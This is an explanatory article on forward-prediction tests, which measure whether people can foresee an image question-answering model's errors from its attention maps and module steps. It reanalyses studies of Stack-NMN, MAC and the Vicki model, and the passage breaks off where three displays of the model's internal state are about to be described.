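# Testing whether a model's intermediate outputs help people predict its errors

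## What a forward-prediction test measures

A forward-prediction test measures how well people can predict an AI model's mistakes. Each participant sees a question and the model's intermediate outputs, which are whatever the model produces between the question and its final answer, but doesn't see the final answer. The participant then predicts whether that answer is right. Researchers use the test to check the common assumption that a person who can follow an interpretable model's steps can also tell when the model is about to fail.

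In a hypothetical trial, a participant sees a computer-generated scene of simple solid shapes and a question asking whether any spheres lie to the left of a small gray block. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) uses this question to illustrate a model that locates the gray block, searches the area to its left, and then decides whether a sphere is there. For each step, the participant sees an attention map, which shows how much weight the model gave to each region of the image or each word of the question. Suppose the first map highlights the correct block, but the next highlights an empty stretch of floor, although a sphere is plainly visible on the left. The participant infers that the model will probably answer "no," knows that the true answer is "yes," and marks the model "wrong." If the model did answer "no," the prediction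 counts as correct.

### Place among evaluations of interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability into three types by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation measures how well real users do their real task with a model's explanations, such as whether doctors catch more errors when diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part and the experiment costs less. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher uses a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when human experiments have already validated the type of model being evaluated.

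A forward-prediction test is a human-grounded evaluation, and Hu and colleagues describe theirs as one. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a study's claim match its type of evaluation, which limits what a good score can establish. A good score on pictures of blocks and spheres supports a claim about how well people understand the model's behavior on such pictures. Only an application-grounded study could show whether a radiologist would catch more of a diagnostic model's mistakes.

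Human experiments of any kind are uncommon in this field. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but identified only 128 (0.7%) that tested the explanations with people. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so the true share is probably higher, although even a tenfold undercount would put it at only 7%. Many of the 128 papers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which measures their opinion rather than their understanding.

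Because human participants are expensive, researchers increasingly use AI models instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trained a separate "agent model" on each type of explanation and used its success at predicting the explained model to estimate how useful people would find that type. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found a serious weakness in a related approach, which uses language models as the simulated participants. On several datasets, the simulators matched more than 70% of a text classifier's outputs when given only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior. Half of the test items were classifier errors, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 50%, and one that reached 70% must have reproduced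 at least 40% of the errors. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. A high score from such a simulator may therefore reflect how similar the two AI models are, and it is weak evidence of what a person would learn from the same explanation.

### Forward prediction, output prediction and answer checking

The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "forward simulation/prediction" for the task of predicting the model's output, regardless of the true answer. A clearer name for that task is output prediction. Hu and colleagues use "forward prediction" for the narrower task of saying whether the output is right, which they also call failure detection. Answer checking differs from both because the person can see the answer they are judging.

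*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested both forward prediction and output prediction on the same image question answering model, which chose from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. Output prediction is usually harder, because a participant might well expect the model to miscount a crowd without knowing that it often answers "2" when the question begins with "How many." But a participant can also succeed at output prediction and fail at forward prediction. Someone who knows that the model labels every small brown bird a sparrow, but cannot identify birds, will predict the output without knowing whether it is right. For yes/no questions the two tasks are nearly the same, provided that the participant knows the true answer.

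Output prediction needs its own precautions because participants can answer the question themselves and assume that the model will agree. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" and not to give their own belief about the correct one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their test items by whether the model was correct, so that guessing the true label would not work. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test items, since some explanations give away the output. In the counterfactual version, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict what the model will do with a modified input.

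Forward-prediction tests hide the model's answer from participants. If participants could see both the picture and the answer, they could check the answer at a glance, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper. The score would then measure eyesight and general knowledge, and a person who understood nothing about the model would do as well as an expert on it.

The experiment uses easy questions, which people can answer without the model, to stand in for harder cases where they would need it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that users outside the laboratory often cannot check the model's answer. A user may not know the species of a bird, may have hours of surveillance video to get through, or may be blind. A user who has learned that the model fails on partly hidden birds or in bad light would still know when to distrust it.

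However, good performance on easy questions may overstate how much the intermediate outputs would help in the situations that motivate the test. In the trial with the gray block, the participant caught the error by comparing the attention map with a sphere that anyone could see. A user who does not know the right answer cannot make that comparison and has to rely on general warning signs, such as a map that covers the background instead of the bird.

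### The assumption as an argument

People who see a model's intermediate outputs should predict its errors better than people who do not if three premises hold: (1) the intermediate outputs reflect the computation that produces the answer; (2) people can correctly work out from them what the model is doing; and (3) people who know what the model is doing can tell when it will go wrong. Each premise can fail independently of the others.

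Premise (1) concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's actual computation. Hu and colleagues trained one version of their model to follow sequences of steps specified by human experts. They suspect that such a model may output an intuitive sequence by imitation while solving the problem another way. If so, a participant could understand the steps perfectly and still not learn how the model solves the problem. Written explanations from language models raise the same concern, and Hong and Roth cite earlier findings that researchers can manipulate such explanations without affecting the model's predictions.

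As for premise (2), people readily find meaning in attention maps. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried out their own tasks in 2017, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the displays. They were computer vision researchers who knew the model well, so lay participants very likely see such patterns too.

Premise (3) is perhaps the least obvious point of failure. A model can attend to the correct region and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the error happens after the last visible step. One participant in the 2017 experiments complained that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly." A model can also reach the right answer through a faulty step. If the model in the opening example picked the wrong block, but that block also had a sphere to its left, the model would still correctly answer "yes." Such lucky errors should be fairly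 common when there are only two possible answers.

A display may also omit the information that matters. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, trained a small neural network to predict the failures of the same image model. The network predicted success or failure with 81% accuracy when given the model's scores for all 1,000 possible answers. A network given only the top five scores reached 61%. Some participants saw a bar chart of those same five scores, and it did not significantly improve their predictions. The networks had far more training examples than any participant, so their accuracy cannot be compared directly with people's. The results do indicate that a model can contain usable signs of its own failures that a display does not show.

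The experiment also reverses this argument, which leaves a logical gap. According to the argument, people who understand the model will foresee its errors. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that people who predict success and failure better than chance must understand something about the model's decision process. That inference is sound only if nothing except understanding could have produced the good predictions, and whether a study can rule out other explanations depends on what it compares.

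### Three possible comparisons

The simplest comparison is with chance. If half of the hidden answers are right, a person who tosses a coin will score about 50%. A group that scores reliably higher knows something about when the model fails, but it may not have learned this from the intermediate outputs. In one of the 2017 experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 88 people judged 1,000 image-question pairs after only a brief introduction to the model, with no attention maps or other displays. They scored 54.24% when right and wrong answers counted equally, presumably because some questions look hard.

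A study can also compare models by showing one group the intermediate outputs of model X and another group those of model Y. If people predict better with X, then X's failures are easier to foresee under the conditions of the test. This result alone cannot show that the intermediate outputs made the difference, because the models also get different questions wrong, which is why Hu and colleagues had to collect a separate set of 100 successes and 100 failures for each model they tested. If X fails mainly on long, convoluted questions and Y fails at random, participants will do better with X even if they never look at the intermediate outputs.

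A study needs an unaided control to isolate the contribution of the intermediate outputs. In this condition, people make the same judgments about the same model without seeing those outputs. Some studies assign each group of people to a single condition (a between-subjects design), while others test the same people twice. Hase and Bansal had participants predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, with the same test items both times, so that they could attribute any improvement to the explanations. Researchers can also use unaided controls to compare models fairly, by measuring how much each model's intermediate outputs improve people's predictions.

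Even a clear gain over the unaided control does not establish premise (1). An explanation might help people for reasons unrelated to its content, for example because blurred attention maps tend to accompany wrong answers. Hong and Roth therefore treat usefulness and faithfulness as separate questions, and ask whether explanations can help people predict a model even if they do not strictly reflect its reasoning. The absence of a gain is also ambiguous, because any of the three premises could have failed, or the experiment could have been too small to detect an effect.

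### Balanced samples, discrimination and bias

Most models that people use are right far more often than wrong. The share of right answers in ordinary use is the base rate, and for the models that Hu and colleagues tested it ranged from 93% to 98.9%. A participant could therefore score over 90% on an ordinary sample by saying "right" every time. To prevent this, researchers use a balanced sample, in which half of the model's answers are right and half are wrong, so that always saying "right" scores 50%.

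A balanced sample removes the reward for constant guessing, but a single accuracy figure can still conceal large differences between people. Consider two hypothetical judges who each see 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Judge A calls 40 of the right answers right and 20 of the wrong answers wrong. Judge B manages 30 of each. Both make 60 correct predictions out of 100. Their accuracy at any other base rate follows from the formula

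accuracy = (base rate × share of right answers called right) + ((1 − base rate) × share of wrong answers called wrong).

At a base rate of 95%, judge A's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.78, and judge B's is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.60. The table also includes a third judge who says "right" to everything.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Always "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers called right | 80% | 60% | 100% |
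| Wrong answers called wrong | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the balanced sample | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy at a 95% base rate | 78% | 60% | 95% |
| Errors accepted as right | 60% | 40% | 100% |

At the higher base rate, the ranking by accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by errors caught, so the judge who catches nothing has the highest accuracy. Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, judge A accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 190 right ones, while judge B accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 380 right ones. Judge B thus catches 10 more errors but raises 190 more false alarms. Which judge is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error does, which accuracy does not measure.

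Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from bias, a general tendency to call answers right or wrong whatever their quality. Accuracy mixes the two together. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. The hit rate (H) is how often they follow correct advice, and the false alarm rate (F) is how often they follow incorrect advice. Discrimination is usually measured by d′ = z(H) − z(F) and bias by c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A negative c means that the person tends to follow the advice.

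For judge A, H is 0.80 and F is 0.60, which gives a d′ of about 0.59 and a c of about −0.55. For judge B, H is 0.60 and F is 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 0.51 and a c of zero. The judges have nearly the same, rather weak, discrimination. They differ mainly in bias, which accounts for almost all of the 18-point gap in accuracy at the 95% base rate.

Real participants can behave much like judge A. In a 2017 experiment with 88 people, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a raw accuracy of 59.88%, slightly below the 61.52% from always predicting success. Participants predicted success 75.46% of the time. These figures imply that they predicted success for about 79% of the model's right answers and about 70% of its wrong ones. They could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only a little, and were strongly biased towards trusting the model.

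Suppose that seeing tidy, plausible intermediate steps turned judge B into judge A. In ordinary use, the judge's accuracy would rise from 60% to 78%, but the share of errors the judge missed would also rise, from 40% to 60%. Readers of a study that reported only accuracy on an unbalanced sample could not tell this change from real insight into the model. Some evidence from a related task suggests that explanations do not reliably improve discrimination. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed 16 experimental conditions in which people saw an AI's explanations, in most cases alongside its advice, and found no clear overall change in discrimination or bias.

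The 95% column of the toy example also rests on the assumption that the judges would behave the same way when errors are rare as they did when errors made up half of the sample. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the normal workflow than when cancers were common.

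According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies attribute such misses mainly to a shift in bias, with discrimination largely unchanged. People who learn after each decision whether they were correct tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target. Without feedback, the shift is often weaker, and in some classification tasks it reverses. If a model is right 95% of the time and its users regularly find out that its answers were right, they might therefore accept more of its errors than they would in a balanced test. If they never find out, even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

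## The 2018 comparison of modular and non-modular image question answering

A modular network answers a question by chaining together small neural networks, called modules, each with a name and an intended job, such as finding an object. Researchers often described such networks as more interpretable than others, but Hu and colleagues knew of no human study that supported the claim. In 2018 they ran a human study comparing their own modular network with a non-modular network that also works in steps. They asked whether people find the modular steps clearer, and whether seeing those steps gives people "truthful beliefs" about what the model will do.

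Both networks answer questions from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes containing simple solids of various sizes, colors and materials. The questions are also computer-generated and usually take several steps to answer, such as finding one object, looking for others near it, and then counting or comparing them.

### How the modular network works

The Stack Neural Module Network (Stack-NMN) has a controller, nine modules and a memory that stores attention maps. At each step, the controller gives every module a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It also gives a weight to every word of the question, and the highly weighted words act as an instruction to the module. If "red" gets most of the weight, for example, the Find module highlights red things.

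The memory is a stack, so a module can take only the most recent map or maps. It removes its inputs from the top and puts its result there. Hu and colleagues chose a stack so that the modules would work like functions in a computer program, which receive inputs and return a result but cannot alter anything else.

The question that Hu and colleagues use as their illustration, about spheres to the left of a small gray block, takes five steps:

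1. **Find.** The words "small gray block" have the most weight. The module needs no earlier map and produces one that highlights the block.
2. **Transform.** The weight moves to "left." The module removes the map of the block and replaces it with a map of the area to the block's left.
3. **Filter.** The weight is now on words from "are there any spheres." The module makes a new map for those words and keeps the lower of the two values at each position, so that only spheres to the left of the block stay highlighted.
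4. **Filter.** The module repeats the operation on a map that should already contain nothing but spheres.
5. **Answer.** The module combines the image features under the final map with the attended words and gives every possible answer a score. The highest score goes to "yes."

The stack is necessary when a question compares two things. One Find step stores a map of the first group of objects, another stores a map of the second, and the Compare module takes both maps as input.

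For each step, the evaluators saw the name of the module with the highest weight, the words with the most attention, and the resulting map. This display is slightly incomplete because the network runs all nine modules at every step and averages their results by weight. After training, one module usually had more than 98% of the weight, but when Hu and colleagues made the network use only the top module at each step, its accuracy fell by two to four percentage points, depending on how they had trained it. So for at least a few percent of questions, the network needed the small weights missing from the display to answer correctly.

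The last step is harder to follow because the Answer module counts objects, checks whether any exist and names their properties in a single calculation that the display does not break down. If the final map highlights four cubes and the network answers "3," a viewer has no way to predict the mistake.

Earlier modular networks depended on expert layouts, which are the sequences of modules that a human would use for each question. Without these layouts as training targets, one network's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.0%, and another failed to train. Stack-NMN can learn without expert layouts because it chooses modules using continuous weights, which ordinary training methods can adjust gradually. Hu and colleagues tested two versions with people. The *answer-only version* learned from the correct answers alone, while the *layout-supervised version* also learned to reproduce expert layouts.

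### The non-modular network

For comparison, Hu and colleagues used MAC, short for "memory, attention and composition." *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) describes it as a chain of identical cells, 12 by default. In each cell, a control unit weights the words of the question. A read unit uses those weights and the memory from earlier steps to weight regions of the image. A write unit then merges the retrieved information into the memory.

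Hudson and Manning also considered their network transparent. As an example, they show a three-cell version identifying an object that the question describes only by its position. The network's attention moves from a tiny blue block to the sphere in front of it, and then to the purple cylinder that the question is about.

Like Stack-NMN, MAC produces attended words and an image map at every step, but its cells have no names or fixed jobs, so a viewer has to work out whether a given step is finding, filtering or counting something. The memory that passes from cell to cell is also a list of 512 numbers that cannot be drawn as a map, whereas in Stack-NMN the maps are the only information about the image that one module passes to the next. If displays of intermediate outputs help people predict errors, Stack-NMN should have a considerable advantage.

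### The two human tests

Hu and colleagues recruited evaluators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 per example. For the clarity test, they showed 200 examples from each model, along with the model's final answers. Evaluators rated how well they could understand the model's steps on a scale from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear").

The forward-prediction test used 100 right answers and 100 wrong answers from each model, with the final answer hidden. The table shows both sets of results and each model's ordinary accuracy on CLEVR.

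| | Stack-NMN, answer-only | Stack-NMN, layout-supervised | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity rating (out of 4) | 3.33 | 3.47 | 2.46 |
| Forward-prediction accuracy, with 95% margin | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |
| Model's accuracy on CLEVR | 93.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that their model was more interpretable than MAC by both the subjective and the objective measure. They also thought the results fit the intuition that more accurate models are harder to explain.

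The clarity ratings do support the first half of that conclusion. People plainly found the modular display clearer. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error, but assuming one rating per example, the gap between 3.33 and 2.46 would be about six standard errors even if the ratings were as scattered as the scale allows. The gap of 0.14 between the two versions of Stack-NMN is much smaller and could be due to chance.

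### How much 200 judgments can establish

The forward-prediction results are less secure. The calculations in this part are not in the paper, but they use only its published figures.

The published margins imply 200 judgments per model. If a proportion p comes from n independent judgments, its 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and setting n to 200 reproduces all three margins. There were also 200 examples per model, so each example apparently received one judgment, and the evaluators made 125, 109 and 113 correct predictions respectively.

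Guessing would produce about 100 correct predictions and would be very unlikely to produce 125 or more (two-sided p ≈ 0.0005). The other two scores are not clearly above chance, with p ≈ 0.2 for the layout-supervised version and p ≈ 0.07 for MAC. People could therefore predict the answer-only version's failures to some extent, but it is unclear whether they could predict those of the other two.

The answer-only version clearly beat chance and MAC did not, but this does not show that the answer-only version is more predictable. That comparison depends on the difference between the two scores, which is more uncertain than either score. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or √(3.4² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

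| Comparison of forward-prediction accuracy | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only version minus MAC | 6 points | −3.6 to 15.6 | 0.22 |
| Answer-only minus layout-supervised version | 8 points | −1.6 to 17.6 | 0.10 |
| MAC minus layout-supervised version | 2 points | −7.7 to 11.7 | 0.69 |

If the answer-only version and MAC were equally predictable, about 22% of such experiments would still show a gap of six points or more in either direction. The interval also includes a real advantage of 15 points, so the result is no evidence that the models are equally predictable, and the experiment was too small to determine whether they are.

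The usual way to plan an experiment's size is to ask for 80% power, which means an 80% probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a true gap between 62.5% and 56.5%, the number of judgments needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.625 × 0.375 + 0.565 × 0.435) / 0.06² ≈ 1,050.

With 200 judgments per model, the comparison had only about 23% power. It could reliably detect gaps of about 14 points or more. At $0.50 per judgment, a larger experiment with about 1,050 judgments per model would have cost about $525 per model instead of $100.

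The true uncertainty may be greater than the published margins, because the formula treats all judgments as independent. Hu and colleagues do not report how many people took part. If a few evaluators made most of the judgments, the scores depend heavily on how skilled or careful those few were.

The paper also gives only one overall accuracy per model, so readers cannot separate discrimination from bias. Suppose evaluators recognized 62.5% of the right answers and 62.5% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 ordinary answers from the answer-only version, 70 of which are wrong, they would flag about 44 errors and about 349 right answers. Only about one flagged answer in nine would be wrong, which is a little better than the one in 14 expected from picking answers at random.

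Later publications do not appear to add to these data. Hu's doctoral thesis, *Structured Models for Vision-and-Language Reasoning* (2020), reprints the results and their explanation. Hu and colleagues published a journal version in *Applied AI Letters* in October 2021. Its abstract repeats the claim that users can better predict the model's successes and failures but mentions no new human experiment.

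### Different models, different errors

A larger sample would have fixed the imprecision, but the evaluators would still have judged each model on its own failures, and therefore on different questions.

According to Hudson and Manning, most of MAC's errors involve objects partly hidden behind others or counts that are off by one. MAC answered 97.1% of counting questions correctly, compared with 99.1% to 99.5% for every other type. These figures and the overall accuracy of 98.9% imply that counting questions make up roughly 22% of the dataset but about 60% of MAC's errors.

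Without looking at any attention maps, a person who marked every counting question "wrong" and every other question "right" would catch about 60% of MAC's errors and recognize about 78% of its right answers. On a balanced sample, that person would score about 69%, higher than the score for any model in the experiment. The evaluators had no table of MAC's error rates, so they could not have known how well this rule works. But many people would guess that counting is error-prone, and how much that guess helps depends on which kinds of questions a particular model gets wrong.

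Other features of MAC's errors should make them harder to predict. Hudson and Manning cite earlier work in which people answered 92.6% of CLEVR questions correctly, but only 86.7% of the counting questions. MAC is more accurate than people, and it tends to fail on questions that people also find hard. A map that highlights five cylinders is little help to an evaluator who cannot tell whether there are five or six.

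The answer-only version of Stack-NMN makes more than six times as many errors as MAC. Some of its errors presumably occur on questions that people find easy, where a misplaced highlight is obvious. If so, its errors would be easier to predict even if the two displays were equally informative. This would also make accuracy and explainability appear to trade off, because as a model improves, it stops making the obvious errors, and those that remain are hard for anyone to predict.

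The accuracy figures give little support to a general tradeoff. TbD, another modular network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, reached 99.1% accuracy with expert layouts, slightly above MAC. They did not include it in the human tests, so their results don't show whether people would have found its steps clear or its errors predictable. People rated the more accurate version of Stack-NMN as clearer than the less accurate one.

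Hu and colleagues could have reduced the problem by testing the models on the same questions. CLEVR's validation and test sets each contain 150,000 questions. On either set, the answer-only version would get about 10,500 wrong and MAC about 1,650. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would get about 115 of the same questions wrong, and the real overlap is probably larger because hard questions tend to be hard for both. That would have been enough to select 100 questions that both models got wrong, along with 100 that both got right. The questions both got wrong would not be typical of either model's errors, but differences in the questions could no longer explain a difference in the scores.

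A control condition without displays for each model would have served the same purpose. People who saw the displays scored hardly better on the layout-supervised version and MAC than the roughly 54% that Chandrasekaran and colleagues found without displays, although the two studies used different images and questions. If people had scored 56% without displays on the answer-only version's questions, that would be within the margin of error of the 62.5% scored with displays, and it would be unclear whether the intermediate outputs had helped at all.

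The displays also differed in length. Hu and colleagues showed all 12 steps of MAC, more than Stack-NMN uses on average, so MAC's low clarity rating may partly reflect how much people had to read. Hudson and Manning illustrate MAC's reasoning with versions of three to six cells, and they found no significant gains in accuracy beyond eight. A test with an eight-cell MAC would have come closer to isolating the effect of named modules.

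### Why a clear display might not help

The layout-supervised version had the highest clarity rating and the lowest forward-prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that its steps merely imitate the expert layouts. The answer-only version had no layouts to imitate and learned which modules to use only from training on final answers, so they think its steps may be more closely tied to how it solves the problem.

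This explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues did not test it, and the difference it explains may not exist. The layout-supervised version scored 0.14 points higher for clarity than the answer-only version, and people were 8 percentage points worse at predicting its errors, but both gaps could be due to chance. It is safer to say that the layout-supervised version scored a point higher than MAC for clarity, and that people were no better at predicting its errors than MAC's.

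One result in the paper also fits poorly with the idea that the layout-supervised version works differently from its display. That version put more than 99.99% of the weight on a single module at each step, and its accuracy fell by less than two points, to 94.8%, when it could use only that module. The answer-only version's accuracy fell further, to 90.0%. The layout-supervised version's display therefore showed more accurately which modules ran than the answer-only version's display did.

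The explanation can still be correct despite this objection if the problem lies inside the modules. Expert layouts specify only which module should run at each step, and training on them does not check what the module computes. A network could run Find, Transform and Answer in the expected order while Find does part of the work that Transform is named for.

The two tests may also have used different mixes of right and wrong answers. Hu and colleagues do not state how they chose the 200 examples for the clarity ratings. If they drew them at random, between 186 and 198 of each model's examples would have ended in a right answer, which the evaluators could see. In the forward-prediction test, half of the examples ended in a wrong answer. A display may be easy to follow when the model is working well but give little sign that the model is about to make an error.

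### Whether modules do what their names say

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) examined the modules directly by comparing their outputs with what human annotators thought those outputs should be. It introduced the term *module-wise faithfulness* for the degree to which each module performs its intended job. The study did not include a forward-prediction test.

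Their image experiments used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and a sentence and has to judge whether the sentence is true. They gave the networks the intended sequence of modules for every sentence, so that faults could not come from a bad choice of modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a module's selections that were correct with the share of the experts' boxes that it found. A perfect score is 1, but no network could exceed 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that an object detector had proposed.

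One of their examples shows that a module may not do what its name suggests. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black," a network should find all the dogs, remove those that are not black, and compare the two counts. A basic network correctly answered "false," but its Find module had missed one of the two dogs, presumably the one that was not black, because it was already doing some of the filtering. Anyone who trusted the display would see one dog before filtering and one after, expect the network to answer "true," and so mark a right answer as wrong in a forward-prediction test.

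Such departures were common. The most accurate modular network had an F1 score of only 0.11, as the table shows.

| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | Module-wise faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting that corrects for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| … with words encoded in isolation | 67.3% | 0.33 |
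| … with modules pretrained on their jobs | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| … with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the counting module. The flexible version has access to the image's visual features, so it can learn to find and filter objects by itself. Training then does little to make the earlier modules perform their intended functions. A counting module that only adds can't find or filter objects, so its total will be wrong unless the earlier modules have selected the right boxes.

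Another cause is that the numbers a language model uses to represent a word usually carry information about the rest of the sentence too. So in the phrase "red car," a Find module that attends only to "car" may still search for red cars, which leaves Filter with nothing to do. The researchers prevented this by hiding from each module the words it was not supposed to attend to.

Both causes probably apply to Stack-NMN. Its Answer module also works from the visual features under the final map. Stack-NMN largely follows an earlier design by some of the same researchers, and Subramanian and colleagues based their flexible counting module on that earlier design. Stack-NMN also encodes each word together with its context, so the "attended words" in its display do not show everything a module received. The same is true of MAC. Hudson and Manning found that encoding words in isolation lowered MAC's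 accuracy only from 98.9% to 98.3% with the full training set, but the loss was much larger with a tenth of the data.

This makes the imitation theory more credible, since even a perfect sequence of modules did not make the individual modules faithful. But it does not explain why the answer-only version would be any better, because that version's modules also learned only from the final answer and could just as easily have learned to do one another's tasks.

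Training the modules' outputs directly was more effective. In experiments on questions about text passages, Subramanian and colleagues scored how far the modules' selections departed from the annotated passages, so lower scores were better. Training some modules on what they should select lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the network's answers. In a related comparison, adding a module that could extract an answer directly from the text also improved the network's answers, but it raised the score from 6.9 to 9.5. A developer who selects models only for accuracy may therefore end up with less faithful ones.

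Low faithfulness in this sense need not make a model unpredictable. The measure counts a module as unfaithful whenever its output differs from the annotation, even if the module does the right task badly. In the most faithful image network, Find scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, an uncommon object that the network had probably not learned to recognize. In a forward-prediction test, a map that misses the safety pin would usefully warn the viewer that the network had not found it. Maps are misleading in cases like the two dogs, where the network reaches the right answer from a map that looks wrong, or the wrong answer from a map that looks right. Subramanian and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of case occurs, and their F1 scores cannot show how much a viewer would gain or lose by trusting the maps.

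## Predicting an image model's failures with and without attention maps

The 2018 comparison of modular and non-modular networks had no control group that made predictions unaided, but two papers on another image question answering model did. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied this model, which they nicknamed Vicki, in a 2017 preprint and a 2018 conference paper. Some people predicted Vicki's behavior from the image and question alone, while others also saw a display of its internal state. Both groups judged the same model on the same questions, so their scores are directly comparable.

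### The model and the two tasks

Vicki learned from 248,349 pairs of photographs and questions. It scored 62.2% on its dataset's standard test, compared with 83.3% for people. Many of its errors followed patterns that an observer could learn without seeing the model's internals. For example, when asked the color of the grass in a picture without any, Vicki tended to answer with one of the scene's dominant colors, such as "blue." Earlier research had also found that, 49% of the time, it reached its final answer after only half of the question.

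Participants did either forward prediction (the papers' "failure prediction") or output prediction ("knowledge prediction"). For forward prediction, Vicki's answer counted as right if it matched at least three of ten answers that people had given earlier. For output prediction, participants chose from all 1,000 possible answers.

For forward prediction, the researchers paired each question with a photograph it was originally asked about, because a question about an umbrella has no right answer if the photograph doesn't show one. For output prediction, they paired questions with random photographs. In earlier research, about 79% of such pairings made no sense, but Vicki always had to give an answer.

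### What people expected without training

In the first survey, the 88 people who tried forward prediction after only a brief introduction did barely better than chance and were strongly biased towards expecting the model to succeed. They often expected it to get questions with numerical answers right, although counting was one of its weaknesses.

Another 173 people tried to predict Vicki's exact answers on 1,000 question-image pairs, 300 of which combined a question with a random image. They were right 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes," Vicki's most common answer, would have been right 15.79% of the time.

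### Learning from feedback

For the main study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues selected seven common questions, including "What time is it?", "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?" Each participant saw only one question, paired with 50 training images and then 50 test images. In the feedback conditions, participants learned after each training prediction whether Vicki had been right or, in output prediction, what it had answered, and they also saw a running score. Nobody received feedback during the test.

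The 2018 paper reports 28,000 responses from 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker could take part only once, because a returning worker would already know something about the model.

| Task | Same response every time | People without feedback | People after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | 58.29% (always "right") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| Output prediction | 13.4% (always "no") | 21.27% | 51.11% |

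Feedback therefore added 13.09 points in forward prediction and 29.84 points in output prediction. People learned, for instance, that Vicki usually answered "no" when asked if it was raining, and that it gave the time as "daytime" rather than a clock time.

The people who received feedback must have improved at output prediction partly by learning which kinds of images led to which answers. Someone who always gave Vicki's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43%, about 20 points less than they did.

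The papers report no such baseline for forward prediction, which matters because each person saw only one question. Suppose that Vicki answered the seven questions correctly 95%, 90%, 75%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 18% of the time. These rates are invented, but their average is 58.29%, as in the study. A participant could learn from the feedback that Vicki usually got their question right, or usually got it wrong, and then make the same prediction for all 50 test images. Such participants would average 76% without being able to tell which of Vicki's answers were right. The real rates may have been closer together, and this strategy would then have gained less, but the published figures do not show how much of the 13-point gain it could explain.

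Feedback could also have taught people how the researchers scored the answers. One participant wondered whether Vicki's answers about multicolored umbrellas were "automatically marked wrong" for naming only one color. Knowing this would help in the test, but it would teach people more about the scoring rule than about the model.

In the 2017 preprint, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried teaching people with montages, each containing 4 to 16 images for which Vicki gave the same answer. People guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time during training, but scored only 41.6% when tested on single images. People who had trained on single images scored 51.1% on the test. The researchers suspect that looking for what the images in a montage had in common distracted people from the details of each image. Only 14 people trained with montages, so the size of the difference between the two groups'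 scores is uncertain.

### Three displays of the model's internal state

The researchers tested three displays in addition to feedback:

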